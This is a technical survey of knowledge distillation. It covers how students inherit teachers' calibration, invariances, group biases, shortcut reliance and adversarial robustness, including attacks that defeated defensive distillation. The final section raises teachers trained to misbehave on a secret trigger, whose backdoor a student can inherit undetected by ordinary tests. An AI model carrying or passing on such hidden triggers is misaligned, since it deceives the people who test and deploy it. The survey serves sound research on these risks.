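The original pairs closely follow the arithmetic of the 95% example. In the first pair, the reported figures imply an average confidence of about 89% for the teacher and 90% for the student, but the student was nearly 7 points less accurate. In the second pair, the teacher and student had about the same accuracy and almost the same calibration error.

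Softening helped both students, but better calibration may not fully explain why. The first teacher's adaptive calibration error rose from 0.081 to 0.131 because the teacher became underconfident. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher offsets the extreme confidence of the true labels in the loss. If so, the best teacher for this loss is somewhat less confident than a calibrated one. Better calibration also does not guarantee a better student, as the results on label smoothing showed.

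### Teachers that are uncertain about their mistakes

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, tried to make the teacher less confident only where it is likely to be wrong. They fine-tuned a teacher based on BERT, an older language model, with a loss that rewards spreading probability over more classes on examples the teacher finds difficult. They also corrected the soft label whenever the teacher's top choice was wrong. If $p_w$ is the probability of the wrong choice and $p_y$ that of the true label, the correction moves

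$$\delta = \min\{0.5\,p_w,\; 0.7\,(p_w - p_y)\}$$

from the first to the second. A teacher that gave the wrong answer 0.8 and the right one 0.1 would now supply 0.4 and 0.5. The other probabilities stay as they were, which preserves the dark knowledge about those classes.

The researchers tested five text-classification datasets, with labels ranging from 4 news topics to 150 kinds of user request. A four-layer student averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 88.2% under ordinary distillation. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of banking query, it reached 91.2%, compared with 80.8%. The researchers also report a large advantage over temperature scaling, but their temperature-scaling results are identical to the ordinary distillation results in another comparison, so they may not have tested a separately calibrated teacher.

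The effect on confidence was mixed. On Banking77, the students' average confidence in wrong answers was 28%, against 75% to 86% for three rival methods. But their ECE over all answers was 36 points, against 4 to 8 for the rivals, and it was worse than the rivals' on all five datasets. The students had become underconfident, which *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* defends as the safer error. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers better. On Banking77, a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 83% under ordinary distillation. For a system that hands over its least certain answers, this ranking may matter more than ECE, provided someone resets the threshold for doing so.

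A language-model teacher can pass on overconfidence too. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, distilled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a much smaller classifier on algebra problems with five possible answers. The teacher averaged 74.5% confidence and 44.7% accuracy, and the student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. They then trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations, and used its probabilities as soft labels instead. The probe was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and its student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. Using the probe reduced the student's gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6, although neither student was much better than guessing.

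### Soft and hard labels compared

According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, hard labels make models overconfident because the targets are always zero or one, and soft labels reduce the problem. This fairly describes a classifier that sees the same small dataset many times, but *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a paper from Samsung, found that it does not apply to language-model pre-training. The students in its experiments had 3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with Llama 3 8B as the teacher.

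| Training target | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True next token (hard label) | 0.3 |
| Teacher's top 12 tokens | 4.7 |
| Teacher's top 50 tokens | 1.8 |
| About 12 tokens sampled from the teacher | 0.2 |
| Teacher's full distribution | 0.2 |

Training on the hard labels gave almost perfect calibration, so full soft labels could improve it only slightly. Each next token is in effect a random draw from the possible continuations of a text, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those draws.

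The truncated soft labels were much worse, and the teacher's calibration was not to blame. In similar experiments with a smaller student, the teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, yet training on its top three tokens produced an ECE of 10.6 points. The gradient explains why. With only the top K, the usual $q_i - p_i$ becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{j\in K} p_j\Big)\,q_i - p_i$$

for a token in the top K. This is zero when $q_i = p_i / \sum_{j\in K} p_j$. If the top K tokens together have a probability of 0.8, the student learns 0.5 for a token to which the teacher gave 0.4, and zero for every token outside the top K.

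Training can also account for the probability of the omitted tokens. One version treated them all as a single extra token, which cut ECE to 0.4 points with K = 50. Another gave their probability to the true next token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), training on a similar mixture of the top 128 probabilities and the true next token achieved the same validation loss as training on the full distribution, although that result is about prediction, not calibration.

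The hard labels in these tests came from real text, so the tests don't show how a student would do with hard labels from a teacher. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, by Ziyao Cui and Jian Pei, gives some evidence for small classifiers. Students trained on the teacher's top choices for images of digits had about the same average uncertainty as the teacher. But the teacher had also trained on hard labels, which may explain the similarity, and Cui and Pei did not train a soft-label student for comparison.

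The quality of soft labels also depends on who makes them. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), models trained on the distribution of human annotators' labels matched human uncertainty better than models trained on single labels, and notably better than those trained on synthetic soft labels.

### One sampled answer per question

When a student trains on sampled text, it usually sees only one of the many answers the teacher might have given. Cui and Pei separate three sources of randomness: the teacher's choice of answer, the student's starting weights, and the trained student's own sampling. They also distinguish variation between separately trained students, which would ideally be near zero, from variation in a single student's answers, which would ideally match the teacher's.

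Cui and Pei prove that, for linear regression, the differences among students grow in proportion to the variance of the teacher's noise. In small neural networks, the differences grew faster than the variance. They also distilled GPT-2 into ten copies of the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. Small changes to the students' starting weights increased the differences among these students, but raising the teacher's temperature did not. Each student's answers also varied noticeably less than the teacher's, which they attribute to training on a single sample from a wide distribution.

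In another of their experiments, however, twenty students with the same training answers and starting weights produced answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's. Single-answer training evidently can narrow a student's range of answers, but does not always do so.

They tested three remedies, using three or five teacher answers per question. The simplest trains on all of them. Averaging combines the answers into a less noisy target, whose variance falls as $1/k$ for $k$ independent answers. Variance weighting also includes the student's own estimate, and weights each model by the inverse of its variance, so the teacher's weight is

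$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}$$

With five answers and variance weighting, the students' average similarity to the correct answers rose from 0.319 to 0.365. The $R^2$ between the teacher's variability and the student's rose from 0.071 to 0.152, which only restored the level of a model fine-tuned directly (0.151). The variance between students went from 0.015 to 0.017, so the remedies did not make them more alike.

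### Teachers with information the student lacks

In many recent forms of on-policy distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student answers from the question alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined how this affects confidence when the model must end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85".

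Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also sees the material $z$. A calibrated student should report $\mu(x)$. But the loss covers the confidence statement as well as the answer, so it pulls the student towards the teacher's confidence. If the extra material helps on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\mu_T(x,z)] > \mu(x)$$

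and the target is too high. A student that solves a problem 40% of the time might learn to report the 98% that would suit a model with the solution in front of it. The student can't correct for this, because it never sees $z$. The extra material also narrows the range of solutions the teacher considers likely, which pushes the student to be more certain throughout its reasoning. A related paper, *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), adds that such material changes the teacher's behaviour as well as its knowledge, so not everything in its probabilities is knowledge worth transferring.

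Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD, changes only the confidence target in training. The student answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers. The student's success rate then replaces the stated confidence in both the student's text and the teacher's extra material. Eight attempts per question were enough. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with one method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

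| Task and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.6 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 26.6 |
| Tool use, before | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 |
| SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.1 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | 22.8 |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues across two models, two tasks and two distillation methods, average confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed every time. These results complicate the paper's conclusion that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearer harm is that confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On tool use, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, largely because almost every answer received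 a score near 100%. The same measure improved in two of the four SDFT tests. But in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence after SDFT stayed close to 100% regardless of accuracy.

CaOPD raised that ranking score on tool use to 55.5%. It also brought average confidence within a point of accuracy, but ECE was still 22.8, so large errors in both directions remained and cancelled out in the average. The improvement partly carried over to new material. Models trained on tool use and tested on chemistry questions had an ECE of 36 points with CaOPD and 60 without it.

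Ordinary on-policy distillation, with a larger teacher and no extra material, doesn't have this mismatch. The teacher may still know things the student does not, so its confidence can be too high for the student. The loss may also be slow to correct a student that is already overconfident. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common version, which scores only the token the student wrote, gives very small updates to high-confidence tokens even when the teacher disagrees. If the student gives its token a probability of 0.99, changing that token's logit affects its log-probability only a hundredth as much as the same change would for a very unlikely token. The paper's alternative matches the two models' probabilities for the token directly, which restores much of the missing signal.

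## Invariances, group bias and adversarial robustness

Some properties of a classifier appear only when a tester changes the inputs or splits the results by group. A classifier may label a photograph differently when the lighting changes, it may make more mistakes on faces of one race than another, and an attacker may be able to force an error with a change too small to see. The distillation loss has no term for any of these properties, but a student can still acquire them from its teacher.

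In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this by comparing a teacher, a distilled student, and a control that had the student's architecture but trained only on true labels. Most of the tests used ImageNet. Some students learned from true labels plus soft labels at temperature 4. Others learned to match the teacher's internal features, either at a middle layer (the Hint method) or at a layer near the output (CRD).

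Comparing the teacher, the distilled student and the control shows whether a property was copied, weakened, amplified or unpredictable. A property is copied if distillation brings the student closer to the teacher than the control is. It is weakened if the student has less of it than the teacher, and amplified if the student has more. It is unpredictable if the teacher's level predicts the student's poorly. These categories can overlap. If a student copies only half of what its teacher has, for example, the property is both copied and weakened.

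### Invariance to colour, cropping and position

Verdict: copied but weakened, mainly when teacher and student have similar architectures.

A classifier is invariant to a change in the input if the change doesn't affect its prediction. Ojha and colleagues trained a 50-layer teacher on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The 18-layer student trained on images with normal colours, so it never received the teacher's outputs for altered ones. The researchers then altered the colours of 50,000 test images and measured how often each model's prediction stayed the same. The rate was 92.5% for the teacher, 71.3% for the control and 82.1% for the student trained on soft labels, about halfway between the other two.

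Two checks suggest that the teacher is the source. Students scored considerably lower when their teacher had no colour training. Artificial soft labels, made by adding random noise to the true labels, raised the score only marginally.

Students also became more invariant to random cropping and to small shifts in an object's position. A preference for shape over texture transferred too. Most image classifiers rely on texture when shown an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The teacher in this test had trained on images with textures taken from other images, and about 81% of its correct answers followed the shape, compared with 21% for the control. Soft labels moved the student's preference towards the teacher's, and giving them more weight in the loss moved it further.

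Training the student to match a middle layer of the teacher did little to pass on invariance to colour, cropping or position. Matching later layers passed on more of the colour invariance, probably because the rest of the network then had less freedom to behave differently.

The teacher's architecture also affected what the student learned. The models above are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. When the teacher was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a convolutional student gained less colour invariance. Its preference for shape barely changed, although the transformer followed shape about 62% of the time.

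### Where a classifier looks and what fools it

Verdict: copied in part, between convolutional networks.

Ojha and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels behind a classifier's score for a given class, to see which regions of an image each model relied on. For 5,000 images, they checked whether the teacher's map was more similar to the distilled student's or to the control's. The distilled student's map was the closer one significantly more than half the time with soft labels and CRD, and slightly more than half the time with Hint. This shows the direction of the change, but not how closely the student's attention matched the teacher's.

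They also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a mistake. They designed the changes using the teacher's weights and kept only the images that fooled the teacher. These images fooled the control 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52%. On CIFAR-100, the effect of soft labels ranged from 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled the distilled students and the control about equally often, so the students had picked up some of their own teacher's weak points rather than becoming more fragile in general. An attacker who can download the teacher could therefore prepare somewhat more effective attacks on a student whose weights are secret.

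One student was more vulnerable than the control to its teacher's adversarial examples, even though distillation hadn't improved its accuracy (69.2%, against 70.0% for the control). Vulnerability didn't rise when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network.

### The decision-boundary explanation

It is surprising that a student should learn how its teacher responds to altered colours when it has seen only normal ones. Ojha and colleagues explain this with a simple two-class model. A linear classifier with $m$ input features calculates a score $w^\top x + b$, and the sign of the score decides the class. If the true labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$, training on them requires only that

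$$y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) > 0$$

for every example. Many different boundaries between the classes satisfy this. A student that matches the teacher's scores must instead satisfy

$$w^\top x_i + b = w_t^\top x_i + b_t$$

where $w_t$ and $b_t$ are the teacher's parameters. Each example now supplies an equation, and there are $m+1$ unknowns. With $m+1$ sufficiently varied examples, the only solution is the teacher's own parameters. For two features, three points that don't lie on one line are enough. The student then agrees with the teacher everywhere, including on kinds of input that neither model's developer thought to test.

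This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because the student may be unable to represent the teacher's function or training may not find it. The researchers looked for a similar effect in digit classifiers. They trained the teacher on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits on patches of photographs, but trained the students only on the grey ones. They then measured how much two models' predictions overlapped across planes through three random images, with 1 meaning identical. On coloured digits, overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for the control and 0.67 for the student trained on soft labels. The corresponding figures were 0.47 and 0.59 on photographic backgrounds, and 0.91 and 0.93 on grey digits, where there was little room for improvement.

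These results also help explain the low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found. Ojha and colleagues likewise found that distilled students agreed with the teacher only slightly more often than the control did on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The difference could be much larger on unusual versions of the images. For example, some methods raised agreement from 12% to at least 30% on images reduced to edges. Two models trained on the same photographs agree on most of them even without distillation, so tests on unfamiliar inputs may better show what a student inherits from its teacher.

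### Behaviour that comes from the teacher's architecture

Verdict: copied but weakened, when the teacher's architecture suits the task better than the student's.

The tendencies a model gets from its design are called inductive biases. For example, a convolutional network recognises a digit almost equally well wherever it appears in an image, because the same filters cover the whole image. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it must learn from data to recognise the digit in each position. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether soft labels alone could pass on inductive biases. All the models trained on ordinary digits, and the table shows their accuracy on ordinary, resized and shifted ones.

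| Model | Ordinary | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no teacher | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected, no teacher | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional, fully connected teacher | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

Distilling from the convolutional teacher closed about two-thirds of the gap on resized digits but less than a quarter on shifted ones. Part of the improvement came from distillation in general, since a fully connected teacher also helped a little. A convolutional student with a fully connected teacher lost less than a percentage point on resized and shifted digits, even though its teacher did badly on them. A student's architecture can evidently keep it from picking up some of its teacher's weaknesses.

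Abnar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language. They tested whether models chose the right verb in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", where a misleading noun stands between subject and verb. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, did better than transformers. In language models, average accuracy across difficulty levels was 94.0% for the LSTM and 91.9% for the transformer. A transformer distilled from the LSTM scored 93.0%, while one distilled from another transformer scored 89.6%.

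### Unequal treatment of groups

Verdict: copied, whether the teacher is less fair than the student would otherwise be or fairer.

A distilled student may treat groups unequally because it copied its teacher, or because it is too small to learn the less common cases. The control separates these causes. If $b_T$, $b_C$ and $b_D$ are the same measure of bias for the teacher, the control and the distilled student, then

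$$b_D - b_T = (b_C - b_T) + (b_D - b_C)$$

The first bracket is the difference that exists without distillation, usually because the student is smaller. The second is the effect of distillation.

Ojha and colleagues removed the first cause by giving teacher and student the same architecture. Both classified faces from seven racial groups as male or female. The student's training images had a mix of races that made the control roughly equally accurate on all of them. The teacher's images had a different mix, which made it more accurate on average but worse on one race. Learning from this teacher's soft labels improved the student overall but helped less on that race, creating a gap that the student's own images and size don't explain.

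Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, studied teachers that were fairer than the control. They measured the equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between groups in the share of positive cases a model detects or in the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, whichever is larger. The tasks included detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities and detecting toxic posts. The table gives the difference in percentage points at the highest temperature in the usual range, which was 10 for smiles and 9 for posts.

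| Task and groups | Teacher | Control | Distilled student | Difference without distillation | Effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 | +3.2 | −3.5 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.0 | +5.3 | −3.4 |

In these cases, the bias came from the smaller architecture, and distillation removed much of it. The improvement depended on temperature. For smiles, the distilled student's figure fell fairly steadily from 6.0 at temperature 1 to 5.0 at temperature 10. The trend ended at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities were nearly equal across answers and carried little information.

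Mohammadshahi and Ioannou conclude that higher temperatures make students fairer. But their results would look the same if higher temperatures only made the students more like their teachers, and the teachers happened to be fairer. In that case, a higher temperature could make a student less fair when its teacher is biased.

Their tests on individual classes support this reading. For each ImageNet class, they compared five distilled students with five controls and tested whether accuracy on the class had changed relative to overall accuracy. Of the 1,000 classes, 77 differed significantly at temperature 2 and 408 at temperature 10. About 50 would differ by chance at the 5% significance threshold, so the effect is small at temperature 2 and much larger at temperature 10. Between the same two temperatures, the number of classes on which the students differed from the teacher fell from 314 to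 86. On CIFAR-100, the number of classes on which students differed from controls rose from 5 to 22, with about 5 expected by chance. Mason-Williams and colleagues, however, had found that higher temperatures reduced copying, so the effect of temperature probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

### Hard classes and small groups

Verdict: amplified where the teacher is confidently wrong, and otherwise unpredictable.

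Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the hardest classes. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled ImageNet classifiers of different depths and compared each student with an identical network trained on true labels. The table shows the change in average accuracy and in accuracy on each model's ten worst classes, in percentage points.

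| Student | Teacher | Ten worst classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 18 layers | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 layers | 34 layers | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 layers | 50 layers | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 layers | 34 layers | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 layers | 50 layers | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 layers | 50 layers | −0.43 | +0.39 |

Small capacity can't be the whole cause, because each comparison is between networks of the same size, and the losses also occurred when the student was as large as its teacher. The individual figures are noisy because ten ImageNet classes have only 500 validation images in total, but all six changes are in the same direction.

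Distillation also lowered accuracy for some demographic groups. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, it raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. They used a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had a hundred times as many training images as others, and sorted the classes into ten bands by the teacher's accuracy. For each band they calculated the teacher's average margin, its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. The average margin was negative in five of the ten bands, and in those bands the student inherited the teacher's mistakes and generally added to them, making it less accurate than the teacher.

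Distillation doesn't necessarily harm a class just because it is rare. It improved the worst class by 3.3 points on the standard version of CIFAR-100 and by 4.4 points on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. A class with few examples may still be easy to learn, in which case the teacher's labels for it are useful.

The proposed remedy is to trust the teacher less on classes it handles badly. Instead of one weight $\lambda$ on the soft labels, each class $y$ gets its own:

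$$\lambda_y = \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{x\mid y}\Big[p_y(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq y} p_i(x)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, and the average is over examples of class $y$. These examples must be held out, because a large teacher may classify all its training images correctly. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% with true labels, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with separate weights. On ImageNet, separate weights recovered most of the accuracy that the ten worst classes had lost through distillation.

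Combining several teachers doesn't avoid the problem. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that distilling an ensemble widened the differences between groups, although ensembles themselves do not widen them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) cites five earlier studies in which distillation from a strong teacher to a weaker student harmed minority groups.

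### Resistance to shortcuts

Verdict: weakened, mostly because the student is smaller.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier may learn to recognise the water. Debiasing methods discourage shortcuts during training, and developers may hope that a student of a debiased teacher will be debiased too.

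In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested eight of these methods on two language tasks and two image tasks, with networks of up to five sizes. They measured performance on ordinary test data and on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On average, distilled students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below on the harder cases. They concluded that distillation undermines debiasing.

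Its other comparison suggests a different cause. Small models trained with the same debiasing methods but no teacher did about as well on the harder cases as the distilled ones, differing by 0.7 points on average. So small models would lack most of the teacher's advantage even without distillation. Distillation mainly improved performance on ordinary data, which slightly widened the gap between ordinary and hard cases. It also made students more confident, which Cheng and colleagues suspect hurts them when the shortcut fails.

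Resistance to shortcuts carried over best between models of similar size, and a larger teacher sometimes made the smallest students rely more on shortcuts. Better training data helped more than the other two remedies, which were distilling through a series of gradually smaller models and starting the student from some of the teacher's weights. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the figures don't seem to match. The paper reports that the gap between ordinary and hard cases differed by 12.7 points between teacher and student, and that better data cut this to 8.2. But average losses of 5.1 points on ordinary cases and 7.3 on hard ones would widen the gap by only 2.2, so the ranking of the remedies is more trustworthy than the figures.

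A student can also learn a shortcut from the inputs used for distillation, even if the teacher doesn't rely on it. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) tested students that learn only part of what their teacher can do, from images with an artificial shortcut added. Students trained with simple distillation methods performed close to random guessing on test images, while those trained with a more advanced method, SubDistill, still performed well. If the object and the shortcut always appear together, the teacher's answers on those images can't show which one the teacher is using.

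Penalising shortcuts directly during distillation has had modest results so far. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) tested such a method on heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The method had the lowest error of those compared on three of six teacher–student pairs, including the most difficult one, where its error score was 86.1, against 86.9 for ordinary distillation. On another pair it did slightly worse than ordinary distillation, with 94.2 against 93.7.

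### Defensive distillation

Researchers once hoped that distillation would protect a network from adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a teacher at a high temperature and used its soft labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. They ran the second network at temperature 1. The success rate of a standard attack fell from 95.9% to 0.5% on handwritten digits and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10.

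The protection was only apparent, and it came from the scale of the logits. Training at temperature 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, these large logits push the probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and a small change to the image has almost no measurable effect on them. An attacker who uses changes in the probabilities to choose which pixels to alter therefore gets no useful signal. The standard attack used the logits instead, but it treated all changes in them as equally important, and the larger scale made this flaw much worse.

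In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 again before calculating the attack and made two other small changes. This attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits while altering fewer than 5% of the pixels. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The defence had changed the scale of the network's outputs without removing its vulnerabilities.

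### Learning robustness from a robust teacher

A student's adversarial robustness can't be predicted from its teacher's. Students are most robust when they are trained on adversarial examples and the teacher's predictions are uncertain on examples the students can't learn.

A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer when an attacker changes the image within a set limit. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, which means attacking the network at every training step and training it to give the correct label for the altered image. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, examined whether a small network could get this robustness from a teacher. A teacher without adversarial training and its students got every attacked image wrong. A teacher with adversarial training classified 44.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a small student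 that learned from its soft labels on unaltered images reached 38.2%.

Robustness acquired this way is easily lost when true labels are added to the loss. The student's 38.2% robust accuracy came from soft labels alone. It fell to 28.4% when true labels made up just 1% of the loss and to 9.7% at 5%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77% to 92%. The true labels apparently rewarded the student for using features that predict the class well but are easy to attack, although true labels can also correct a teacher's mistakes. Raising the temperature above 10 made little difference. Other teachers passed on much less robustness. A larger and more robust teacher, with 56.6% robust accuracy, produced a student with 21.7%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%.

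*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also concluded that standard distillation does not preserve robustness. It proposes training the student to match the teacher's input gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Under certain assumptions, a student trained this way is provably at least as robust as its teacher.

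Goldblum and colleagues instead added attacks to distillation. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The teacher labels an unaltered image $x$ with its probabilities.
2. The training program searches for the change $\delta$, within the allowed limit, that most increases the student's error.
3. The student classifies the altered image $x+\delta$.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities for the altered image towards the teacher's probabilities for the original.

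The loss is

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x),\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}(x)\big)$$

and $\lambda$ is usually 1, which removes the true labels from the loss. With the original teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's own 44.5%. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, where the student reached 27.6% and almost matched its teacher.

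Much of this robustness came from training on attacks rather than from the teacher. The same small network reached 46.9% with adversarial training and no teacher, and 44.6% with the new method and a teacher that had no robustness. A robust teacher therefore added about 6 percentage points compared with a non-robust one, and about 3 compared with no teacher.

Later methods changed the loss, but it remained unclear how to choose a teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that even the most robust teachers could produce poor students. The results showed no consistent trend when sorted by the teacher's architecture, contrary to the common explanation that the best teachers were too large for their students to imitate.

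Lee and Chung (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 robust networks of the same design with six different methods and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. Among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, there were 8,979 such images for a small design and 1,559 for a large one. These images appear to depend on robust features that the small network can't represent.

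The effect on the student depends on the teacher's confidence. In a two-class version of the problem, let $p$ be the teacher's probability for the true class and $q$ the student's probability for that class on the attacked image. The gradient is $q - p$, as in ordinary distillation. A student that can't detect the relevant feature starts with $q$ near 0.5. If $p$ is also 0.5, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the student. If $p$ is close to 1, the gradient keeps pushing $q$ towards 1, which the student can only achieve by memorising random details of the image. An attacker can then exploit those details on new images, including ones the student could otherwise classify robustly.

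Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network. The student's error under attack approaches zero with the uncertain teacher but stays at about one half or higher with the confident teacher. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the difficult feature at all, which is a more extreme limitation than students have in practice.

Their experiments with real images show the same pattern. They used five methods of robust distillation with two teachers, one very confident on the images that students couldn't learn and the other much less confident on them. The table gives averages in percent at the end of training. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

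| Student result | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7 | 50.6 |
| Range across the five methods | 38.4–43.9 | 48.7–52.7 |
| Fall from peak robust accuracy, in points | 7.2 | 0.5 |

Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the method, but the two teachers also differed in other ways, so the table alone doesn't prove that confidence was responsible. There is better evidence from a wider set of publicly available robust models, where teachers that were more uncertain on the difficult images tended to produce more robust students. The teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with the student's. A developer can therefore screen teachers before distillation by training one reference network, finding the images it can't learn and checking how confident each teacher is on them.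 Even with the better teacher and the best of the five methods, the student got 47% of attacked images wrong.

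## Memorised records and hidden triggers

A student can also inherit its teacher's responses to particular inputs that were not in the student's training data. The teacher may have memorised private records, or someone may have trained it to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. An ordinary test of the student would not reveal that it had inherited either behaviour.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher on data it could only memorise. They scattered points on a plane, gave each point one of three labels at random, and trained a small network until it got every label right. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students given hard labels scored about 30%, roughly chance, while those given the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%. Both groups trained on the same points, and the teacher's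 top choice was always the assigned label, so the improvement must have come from the other information in the probabilities.

A second experiment used addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). The teachers were small transformers trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible questions. A model trained on this task memorises its training questions first and learns the general rule much later. The researchers stopped training early, so the teachers had memorised their own questions but did badly on new ones.

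Students then trained on part of the teacher's 3,830 questions. At temperature 10, even students given a small part did better on the teacher's remaining questions than on questions the teacher had never seen. With a larger part, they answered all the remaining questions correctly but did no better than the teacher on new ones. At temperature 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, the student's performance hardly depended on the teacher. With enough data, some of these students learned the rule that their teacher had not. The high-temperature labels passed on the memorised answers and also kept students from learning the rule.

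### When soft labels determine the teacher

Ojha and colleagues' linear example showed that enough teacher scores leave a student only one solution, which is the teacher itself. Behrens and Zdeborová worked out what this means for memorised data. Suppose a two-class linear teacher has $d$ weights $w$ and has memorised random labels for $n$ records. The student receives the teacher's logit, $z = w^\top x$, for a fraction $\rho$ of the records. Each logit supplies one equation, so the student can calculate all the weights once

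$$\rho n \ge d, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

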